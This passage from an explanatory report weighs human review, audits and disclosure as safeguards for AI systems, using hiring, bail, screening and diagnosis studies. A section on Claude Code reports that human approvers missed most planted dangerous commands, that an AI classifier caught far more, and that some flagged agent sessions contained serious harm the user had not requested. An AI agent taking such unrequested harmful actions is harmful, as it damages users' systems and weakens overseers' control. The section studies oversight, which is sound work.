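| As a filter that misses 20% | 500 × 0.6 × 0.2 | 60 |
| As a cause of better review | 500 × 0.4 | 200 |

In this model, an audit achieves nothing if the employer ignores the report, because *m* stays at 60%. If there is an even chance that the employer acts on the report, the expected number of remaining errors is 250. If the employer has no reviewer, the audit can help only through changes to the tool.

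Transparency mostly works in the same way. Explaining in the manual that the tool often misjudges career breaks may help the recruiter catch those errors, which lowers *m*. Publishing the error rate may push the provider to improve the tool, which lowers *N*. But a notice that invites appeals also leads to a new filter. The notice brings in the cases and the person hearing the appeals filters them, so neither would work well alone.

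### Which layers an engineer may count

Chemical engineers have long faced the temptation to count everything as a layer. Their standard method is layer of protection analysis, which the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, set out in a 2001 handbook. The engineer chooses one accident scenario, estimates how often it will begin, and multiplies that frequency by each layer's probability of failure.

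Suppose the device that controls the level in a chemical tank fails once in ten years, and the tank then overflows unless a separate valve shuts off the flow. The valve fails one time in 100, and so does the wall built to contain a spill, so the chemical should escape about once in 100,000 years. If the valve relied on the same level sensor as the control device, a broken sensor would disable both, so an engineer couldn't count the valve as a separate safeguard.

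A safeguard has to meet three conditions before it enters the calculation:

- It is effective, meaning that it can prevent this particular accident when it works as designed.
- It is independent of whatever started the accident and of the other layers in the calculation.
- It is auditable, meaning that someone can test or document how well it works.

By convention, a layer must also reduce the risk at least tenfold. Engineers usually credit a person responding to an alarm with at most a tenfold reduction, and only if the alarm is clear and the person has enough time. The handbook doesn't normally count training, procedures, warning signs or routine inspections as layers, but they matter because they affect how often the real layers fail.

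The same conditions give mixed results for the hiring tool:

| Measure | Effective against a wrong rejection? | Independent? | Auditable? | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter approves each rejection | Yes, with the full application and time to read it | Partly, if the recruiter sees the tool's score first | Yes, by planting known errors | Yes, after testing |
| The provider publishes its error rate | Only if someone acts on it | No, it relies on other people | Yes | No |
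| The employer notifies applicants and hears appeals | Yes, for people who appeal | Mostly, if a new person hears the appeal | Yes, from the appeal records | Yes, for some errors |
| An outsider audits the tool every year | Only for cases in the sample, if the letters haven't gone out | Yes, if the provider doesn't control the auditor | Yes, by repeating the work | No |

Under the tenfold convention, a recruiter who misses 20% of errors wouldn't qualify, because that is only a fivefold reduction. This seems too strict for hiring. Chemical engineers use rough factors of ten because they are estimating very rare accidents. An employer with 500 errors a year can measure a fivefold reduction and should count it.

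The condition that a layer be auditable matters most for AI. An employer that has never tested its recruiter doesn't know whether the miss rate is 20% or 80%, so it can't use the formula. Someone could plant 100 known errors among the real applications. If the recruiter missed 20 of them, the true rate would probably lie between 13% and 29%. Audit doesn't qualify as a layer, but it provides the evidence the employer needs to count the recruiter as one. This is a stronger argument for combining audit with human oversight than the general advice to have more layers.

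The conditions also apply to each hazard separately. A recruiter who is good at spotting a misread degree may be unable to detect discrimination, which shows up only in the pattern across thousands of applications, but an audit can detect that pattern. The number of layers therefore means little until the company specifies which hazard they address.

### Functions and lines

The best-known American framework, the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST published in 2023, ranks risks rather than safeguards. It is voluntary and has four functions. An organisation governs by setting policies and responsibilities, maps the risks of each system, measures them, and manages them. NIST is updating the framework and will then revise the accompanying playbook of suggested actions.

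The playbook includes versions of all three safeguards but doesn't rank them. It advises organisations to define who oversees a system and to distinguish those people from ordinary users. It also recommends policies on publishing impact assessments and audit results, and on how often to review a system. NIST acknowledges that resources for risk management are "finite in any organization", and suggests scoring risks by likelihood and impact, then directing resources to the most important ones. An employer could use these scores to decide that its hiring tool deserves more attention than its meeting-room scheduler, but not to decide whether to spend the money on a recruiter to oversee the tool or an auditor to examine it.

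The "three lines of defence" model, which is common in banking, divides up responsibility within a company. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, explains how an AI developer could use it:

| Line | Who belongs to it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| First | Research and product managers | Build the system and manage its risks |
| Second | Risk, legal and compliance teams | Advise the first line and challenge its work |
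| Third | Internal auditors | Check both and report directly to the board |

The lines are numbered by their distance from daily work, not by importance. They are closer to a way of making sure that somebody is responsible for each safeguard than to a set of filters, because most of the people in them never see an individual output. The internal auditors aren't independent of the company, and Schuett recommends using external auditors as well. Internal auditors understand the company and can see secret research, while external auditors may lack that access and often see only a snapshot.

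The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% said their organisation followed it. Its popularity is weak evidence that it works, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The best available research concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units. Perceived risk may fall because the audit reassured people, so the finding doesn't establish that actual risk fell.

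Critics of the model say that profit can tempt the first line to take risks, and that the second may lack the expertise to object or see only what the first chooses to show it. They add that each line may assume another has dealt with the problem. Schuett accepts these as real weaknesses but thinks they depend largely on how a company implements the model. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to refute because its defenders can attribute any failure to poor implementation.

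### Canada's sliding scale

Canada has gone further than NIST in turning a risk score into specific duties. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions about people, such as whether to grant a benefit. It sorts each system into one of four impact levels, and the duties grow with the level. These were the main ones in the 2023 version:

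| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
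| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Departments could instead satisfy the review duty in Level II to IV cases by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Other duties, such as testing for bias and telling people how to challenge a decision, apply at every level.

The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed notice even at Level I. It also proposed that departments record complaints and every time a person overrides the system, and use these records to correct problems. This would usefully connect the layers, because a recruiter's overrides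 would become evidence for improving the tool.

The directive implies a ranking of safeguards, without stating one, by dropping some of them as the stakes fall. At Level II in the 2023 version, a department had to notify people and consult an expert, but it could let the software decide alone. Canada therefore reserves human decision-making for serious cases, probably because it costs money for every decision, whereas a department pays for an expert review once. The review is weaker than a fully independent audit, since the department can choose and pay a contractor to do it.

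The impact level comes from the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The risk answers are worth up to 169 points. If the safeguard answers earn at least 80% of their 77 available points, the department deducts 15% from its risk score; otherwise it deducts nothing.

For example, a system with 90 risk points has 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. With 62 points for safeguards, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it moves to Level II. Under the 2023 table, the department would then no longer need a person to make the final decision, even if its other safeguards, such as better data and privacy protection, don't catch the errors that person would have caught.

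Adding safeguards together without ranking them or considering a specific hazard has weaknesses. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department can reach the 62-point threshold without earning those points. A department with 61 points gets no credit, even if it chose more effective measures than one with 62. Still, the questionnaire gives officials a definite answer before they build the system, and they must publish that answer. A chemical engineer's analysis would be more accurate, but most departments don't have the failure rates it requires.

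### When money and attention run short

The main objection to unranked layers is that "use everything" isn't a plan. An employer with €20,000 to spend can't buy every safeguard. Reviewers' time is limited too. If a recruiter has three minutes for each of 10,000 applications and must spend 30 seconds of that on a transparency form, the form takes up about 83 of the 500 hours available for review.

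The multiplication rule partly answers the objection. Because the miss rates multiply, halving any one of them halves the errors that remain. It is usually easier to halve a miss rate of 60% than one of 2%, so the employer should normally begin with its weakest layer. It can also compare specific purchases. Suppose the recruiter misses 60% of the tool's 500 errors, leaving 300, and the employer can afford one of these improvements:

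| Improvement | Calculation | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| The provider halves the tool's error rate | 250 × 0.6 | 150 |
| A second, independent reviewer also misses 60% | 500 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 180 |
| An audit leads to better working conditions for the recruiter | 500 × 0.4 | 200 |

This produces a ranking, but only for this employer and these numbers. A company whose recruiter already catches nearly everything might do better to pay for an audit that looks for discrimination. The most defensible version of the unranked view is that a particular system and hazard may have a best next safeguard, but there is no reason to expect it to be the same everywhere. Finding it requires measurements that few employers have, so many will still need a default, and the hierarchy of controls provides one.

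The number of layers worth having also depends on the stakes. Schuett describes a trade-off between gaps, where nobody covers a risk, and wasteful duplication, where several teams do the same work. For catastrophic risks, Schuett would rather have too much coverage than risk a gap. A developer whose model might help someone make a biological weapon can justify a fourth filter that catches very little, because one miss could lead to thousands of deaths. The employer can't justify the same expense to prevent four wrong hiring decisions.

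The smallest organisations are the least able to layer safeguards. NIST concedes that three separate lines of defence may be impractical for them, and suggests a culture in which experts with real authority question important decisions. But in a firm with one personnel officer, the same person may choose the hiring tool, review its rejections and answer the appeals. Such a firm has to get most of its protection from the provider, before the tool is delivered.

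## Do human reviewers catch AI errors?

A firm with only one personnel officer may still want that officer to check every rejection. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong, how many of its errors the officer corrects, and how many of its correct decisions the officer overturns.

### The break-even point

Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects in time, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. After review, the error rate is

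*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

This is lower than *e* only if

*d* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

For a hiring tool that is wrong 5% of the time, the right-hand side is 19. A reviewer who corrects 60% of errors and overturns 2% of sound decisions has a ratio of 30, so the review helps. In 10,000 applications, the reviewer leaves 200 of the tool's 500 errors and adds 190, which reduces the total to 390. If the provider improves the tool until it errs in only 1% of cases, the same reviewer leaves 40 of the 100 errors and adds 198. Review then raises the total from 100 to 238, because there are fewer errors to correct and more sound decisions to overturn.

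| Tool's error rate | Ratio *d*/*f* needed | Errors without review | Errors after review (*d* = 60%, *f* = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 2,000 | 960 |
| 5% | 19 | 500 | 390 |
| 3% | 32 | 300 | 314 |
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 238 |

When the only choices are "invite" and "reject", the condition is simply that more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. If the tool's error rate is 5%, this reviewer makes 490 overrides and 61% of them are right. At a 1% error rate, only 23% of the reviewer's overrides are right. An employer can estimate this percentage without knowing the tool's error rate by asking experienced recruiters to reassess a sample of overrides.

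The formula weights all errors equally. If a missed error does *k* times as much harm as a wrongly overturned decision, the required ratio falls to (1 − *e*) / (*k* × *e*). With a 1% error rate, the same reviewer is worth having once *k* exceeds 3.3. It may well exceed that in hiring, where a wrongful rejection does more harm than an unnecessary interview, and it surely does for a command that would delete a company's database.

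### People, AI and the two together

The largest body of evidence comes from experiments that compare people, AI systems and combinations of the two. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They combined results from different kinds of task by expressing each as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

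People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In one of the experiments, people used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each:

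| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The break-even formula implies that participants overturned at least 5% of the AI's correct answers on the hotel reviews, and that these mistakes outweighed the errors they fixed. It also implies that participants corrected more than 60% of the AI's errors on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it.

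In October 2026 the same team published an update on generative AI, which produces text, images or code (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). It combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). AI agents found and read the papers, and the team checked only 30 at each stage, so some individual figures may be wrong. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, and their results follow the same pattern.

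These averages are an imperfect measure of oversight. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to the recruiter's position. But the AI in the hotel and bird tasks was wrong in 27% of cases, so participants had many errors to find and needed a ratio of only 2.7, while the recruiter needs 19. The results also varied widely between experiments, and average accuracy doesn't show whether people caught the most harmful mistakes.

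### Recruiters and a biased adviser

The closest test of the hiring example comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminates.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to return. These people served as the "applicants" for jobs and loans. The researchers then trained two versions of an AI to predict how applicants would perform. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, and the "fair" version left them out.

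Next, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals each made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally, and neither very closely. Even when the AI clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the generic AI did influence them. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, those who used the fair AI showed no gender bias, and those who used the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians.

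Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals rejected much of the advice but still adopted its bias. They also overrode the fair AI, partly to follow their own preferences. An employer therefore can't assume that a recruiter who often overrides the tool is correcting its bias.

The result is harder to interpret because participants were paid for accuracy, not fairness, and most would have earned more by following either AI every time. Reviewers who were told to prevent discrimination and given some reward for it might have done better. But real recruiters often face similar incentives. The 13 participants who gave follow-up interviews put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

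### Automation bias in controlled studies

Automation bias can mean acting on a machine's wrong recommendation or missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a 1999 flight simulation by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while people without the aid missed 3%, according to the essay *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026). The participants could evidently notice these events, but many of those with the aid stopped looking for them.

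People miss more errors when they are bored or when errors are rare. The essay also describes Norman Mackworth's experiments of 1948 to 1950, in which people watched a clock-like dial for occasional irregular movements. Their detection rate fell steeply within the first half-hour. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did.

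This means the break-even table is too optimistic about good tools, because it holds *d* at 60% while the error rate falls. A reviewer who sees an error only once in 100 cases will probably catch a smaller share of errors.

Experience doesn't necessarily help people catch AI errors. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. They also describe cases where oversight succeeded, such as British child welfare experts who corrected erroneous advice. Perhaps those experts had information about the families that the algorithm lacked.

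People trusted the machine too much in the flight simulation and too little in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Both errors worsen the break-even ratio, because too much trust lowers *d* and too little raises *f*.

### Judges who override a risk score

American bail hearings provide evidence from real decisions. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, often with a score that estimates the risk. Accuracy is hard to measure because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

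Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to get around this problem. They found that 90% of the judges in their study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. A reviewer who overrides at random reverses wrong and correct decisions at the same rate, so *d*/*f* is 1. Random overrides help only if the algorithm is wrong more than half the time.

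However, the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. This counts against the strongest version of Green's critique, that people can't do what oversight policies require. It also suggests that an employer could gain more by identifying which recruiters override well than by giving them all the same training.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a randomised trial in which a judge saw a risk assessment in some cases but not in others. The assessments didn't make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions less accurate. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the finding about them will probably go out of date sooner than the one about the risk score.

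The judge performed better than the AI in this trial, but combining the two brought no improvement. The averages in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis suggest that it should have, so a person who outperforms an AI doesn't always benefit from its advice.

Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame, because they can point to the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime. A recruiter who approves the tool's rejections has the same protection.

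Such tools can have large effects in marginal cases even if their overall effect is small. *Man and Machine* (2026), a literature review, concludes that they have so far changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all.

### Radiologists who find more cancers with AI

The best evidence for combining people with AI comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI system sent each mammogram to either one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas.

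| Measure | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and they had less reading to do. In the break-even formula, *d* went up and *f* stayed the same.

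Based on these figures, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a gain of 1.4. Cancers diagnosed between screenings fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, which could be chance. Some of the extra cancers found with AI might therefore not have caused symptoms for years. Finding them early may still help those women, but the trial provides stronger evidence of better detection than of better health.

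The trial measured what AI adds to radiologists' work. No group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone, so the trial can't show what the radiologists added or that a person should check every AI decision. It does show that people can work well with AI when the system directs their attention instead of presenting a finished decision for approval. Radiologists, unlike most recruiters, are also trained to search for rare abnormalities.

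### What review adds to a more accurate system

In October 2026 Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented MAI-DxO, a system that works towards a diagnosis step by step. In *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without them. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

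The physicians were generalists, but a hospital would normally give such cases to specialists or a team. The test was also a simulation and did not establish patient outcomes, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

Suppose a generalist physician of this standard reviews the system's diagnoses. The system is right in about 252 of the 304 cases and wrong in 52. If the physician's accuracy on a case is unrelated to whether the system got it right, the physician knows the right answer in 36% of those 52 cases, or about 19. A physician who corrects all 19 and changes nothing else raises accuracy from 83% to 89%.

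But the physician also disagrees with the system in most of the cases it gets right, and can't easily tell these disagreements from the 19 useful ones. If the physician replaces more than 19 of the system's correct diagnoses, or about 8% of them, the gain is lost. The number of useful disagreements is probably lower than 19, because cases the system gets wrong are likely to be difficult for the physician too.

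This is a strong argument against letting a generalist override such a system at will, but a weaker one against human review in general, since a reviewer who is worse at diagnosis can still know something relevant. For example, a nurse may notice that the system is using another patient's blood test. Noticing this takes no diagnostic skill, and the simulated cases included no such mix-ups.

A sensible role for a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI is therefore to check its inputs, watch for specific failures and stop clearly dangerous actions. With the hiring tool, the recruiter might confirm that the software has read each degree certificate correctly, without forming a second opinion on every applicant. The arguments for human review based on responsibility and the right to appeal still hold, because they don't depend on the reviewer being more accurate.

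### Approving the actions of AI agents

Software developers now approve AI agents' actions many times a day. Until recently, Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software, asked permission before each command by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests.

A high approval rate isn't evidence of carelessness. If 99% of commands are harmless, a user who approves 97% of them is refusing too many. Researchers have to plant dangerous commands to test whether users notice them.

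In a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automated classifier, which uses AI to check the agent's actions separately, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943, so adding human approval would have raised the classifier's catch rate by less than one percentage point.

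Fatigue seems to have made testers miss more dangerous commands. Testers missed most of them even early in a session, when they refused about 17%. After 50 or more requests, they refused about 5%. Testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the others, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier. The testers worked in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files. The experiment also used only dangerous commands, so it measured *d* but not *f* for the testers and the classifier. These are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as a general figure, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 143 and 937.

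Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier tasks.

People review larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections were no doubt about taste rather than danger, but they show that people who approve commands by reflex may still read plans.

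### How experience changes reviewers

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, while the rate of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth.

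Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, which would justify approving more of their code. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality. They favour habituation as the explanation because reviewers who approved more also commented less, but better code would also need fewer comments.

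The change was also modest, with 52% of reviewers becoming more approving and 28% becoming less so. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), reports a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, which is conventionally considered small. People appear to stay much more attentive when reviewing finished code than when clicking through permission requests.

Users also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. In Baum and Laux's terms, they relied less on the gate (approving actions) and more on the switch (interrupting the agent).

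Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but users mostly interrupted to get the work done. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and the next was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users who interrupt often to keep a task on course may still miss a dangerous command.

People were also less involved when the work was harder to follow. On Anthropic's service for other companies' software, people were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, partly because long jobs have too many steps to approve.

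### Designing the reviewer's job

The most promising change is to send reviewers fewer cases, chosen because they are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the hiring tool can identify 1,000 doubtful applications that contain 300 of its 500 errors. The error rate in that group is 30%, so the break-even ratio drops from 19 to 2.3. The reviewer who corrects 60% of errors and spoils 2% of sound decisions now fixes 180 and adds 14:

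| What the recruiter reviews | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| All 10,000 applications | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| The 1,000 most doubtful | 180 | 14 | 334 |

The recruiter does a tenth of the work and leaves fewer errors. The Swedish screening programme similarly used AI to decide which mammograms needed two readers. The method depends on the tool measuring its own uncertainty accurately, and the recruiter never reviews the 200 errors outside the doubtful group.

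Giving the person and the AI different parts of a task also looks promising. In hiring, for example, the AI might check qualifications while the recruiter reads the cover letters. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations with some division of labour did better than those without. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the division of labour may not have caused the improvement, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

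Some experimental evidence supports having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI, such as showing its advice only after they had decided. Participants using these designs followed wrong advice less often than those who simply received the advice with an explanation. However, participants liked the most effective designs least. Deciding first also takes as long as doing the job without the tool, so an employer might reserve it for doubtful or high-stakes cases.

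Limits on workload should help if the decline after 50 permission requests reflects fatigue. But fresh testers also approved many dangerous commands, so limits won't be enough on their own. Asking for approval of a whole plan, or only of irreversible steps, reduces the number of requests and gives people something worth reading. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals, but they didn't test either.

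Reviewers also need feedback on their performance. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got none on their own decisions or the AI's, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and biases, and monitoring the combined results of the reviewer and the AI.

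The errors an employer plants to measure *d* can provide that feedback if the recruiter later learns which ones they missed. The employer can measure *f* with a sample of sound decisions. Wolfe's results suggest that planted errors may also improve detection by making errors less rare, although a recruiter who expects them may overturn more sound decisions too. The employer has to remove the planted cases before sending any letters.

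ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, proposes not relying on human oversight that fails such tests. For the hiring tool, a recruiter who can't reach a ratio of 19 across all applications would do better to spend the same hours on doubtful cases and on appeals, where the applicant has already pointed to the possible mistake, than to review every application.

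## Does disclosure change what companies and users do?

A recruiter can correct an error by overriding the hiring tool, but publishing the tool's error rate corrects none of its 500 errors until somebody responds. The best research on whether people respond to disclosure comes from outside AI.

### From a published figure to a better product

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, divide the process into six steps, which they call an action cycle. It can fail at any of them:

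| Step | In the hiring case | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A rule requires disclosure | The provider must publish its error rate | The rule doesn't specify how to measure errors |
| New information appears | The provider publishes 5% | It tested the tool on unusually easy applications |
| Users take it in | Employers read the figure and understand it | The figure is on page 60 of the manual |
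| Users act | Some employers buy a different tool | No rival publishes a comparable figure |
| The discloser notices | The provider connects lost sales with errors | It blames its prices |
| The discloser responds | It improves the tool | It finds an easier test |

Suppose the provider has 200 customers. If 60% of them notice the figure, half of those understand it, and a fifth of those have a better tool to switch to, then 12 customers leave. If each paid €10,000 a year, the provider loses €120,000 a year. That justifies a repair costing €100,000, but probably not one costing €1 million.

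Fung and colleagues found that people use new information when it helps them achieve their goals, fits how they already make decisions, and is easy to understand. They also need a choice. For example, labels on hazardous substances in American workplaces had little impact, partly because workers couldn't easily change jobs or working conditions.

Disclosure can also change behaviour without achieving its purpose. For example, a shopper may use a nutrition label to choose biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat. Likewise, an employer might benefit from switching to a hiring tool with a disclosed error rate of 4%, without helping the older applicants affected by most of its mistakes.

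Companies sometimes respond to disclosure before any user does. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic emissions nearly a year before the government first published their pollution figures.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known evidence for disclosure comes from restaurant hygiene grades. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began issuing grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could see the results.

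Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection records, quarterly revenue for 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions across California. Before restaurants displayed hygiene grade cards, their revenue didn't depend on their hygiene scores. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. The cards raised hygiene scores by about 5%, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. According to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group at Harvard, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003.

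The hospital figures were crucial because inspectors might have become more lenient once a grade could cost a restaurant money. Fewer illnesses would suggest that kitchens really had become cleaner.

But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that this result disappeared with better data and methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen anyway. When they ran the same analysis on neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. In their working paper, they add that a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, which makes false positives likely. Designs that avoid this problem can't reliably detect even a substantial benefit.

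In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion. They confirmed that admissions in Los Angeles fell clearly compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. That is possible, but the outbreak is a simpler explanation. The evidence that customers responded to the grades remains fairly strong, but the effect on illness is unknown.

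Grades also depend on the people who award them. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant had an A, so customers could learn almost nothing from the grade. In New York, a good score barely predicted how clean the restaurant would be at its next inspection.

Where the information appears matters too. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the city of San Francisco and the review site Yelp, tested the effect of showing hygiene scores on the pages where people choose a restaurant. It reports that posting the scores reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to better ones. A prominent alert about poor hygiene reduced it by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one.

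Disclosure is less complete when companies can choose whether to disclose. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that after Maricopa County, Arizona, adopted voluntary restaurant hygiene grade cards, only 58% of inspections led to a grade online. An employer comparing hiring tools would face the same gaps if only some providers published an error rate.

### Pollution registers and water reports

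In 1986 the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which factories report their releases of listed chemicals. Reported releases fell by nearly half over roughly the first decade. James Hamilton, an American economist, found that companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the government first published the figures in 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose share prices fell most then cut their emissions more than their competitors did.

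Investors therefore seem to have read the register even if few local residents did. But pollution law also became stricter in this period, so disclosure can't account for the whole decline. Some of the reported decline also didn't reflect less pollution. Fung and colleagues note that some companies changed their estimating methods or may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were more toxic. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with government air monitors and found the large reductions companies reported for lead and nitric acid didn't match the measurements.

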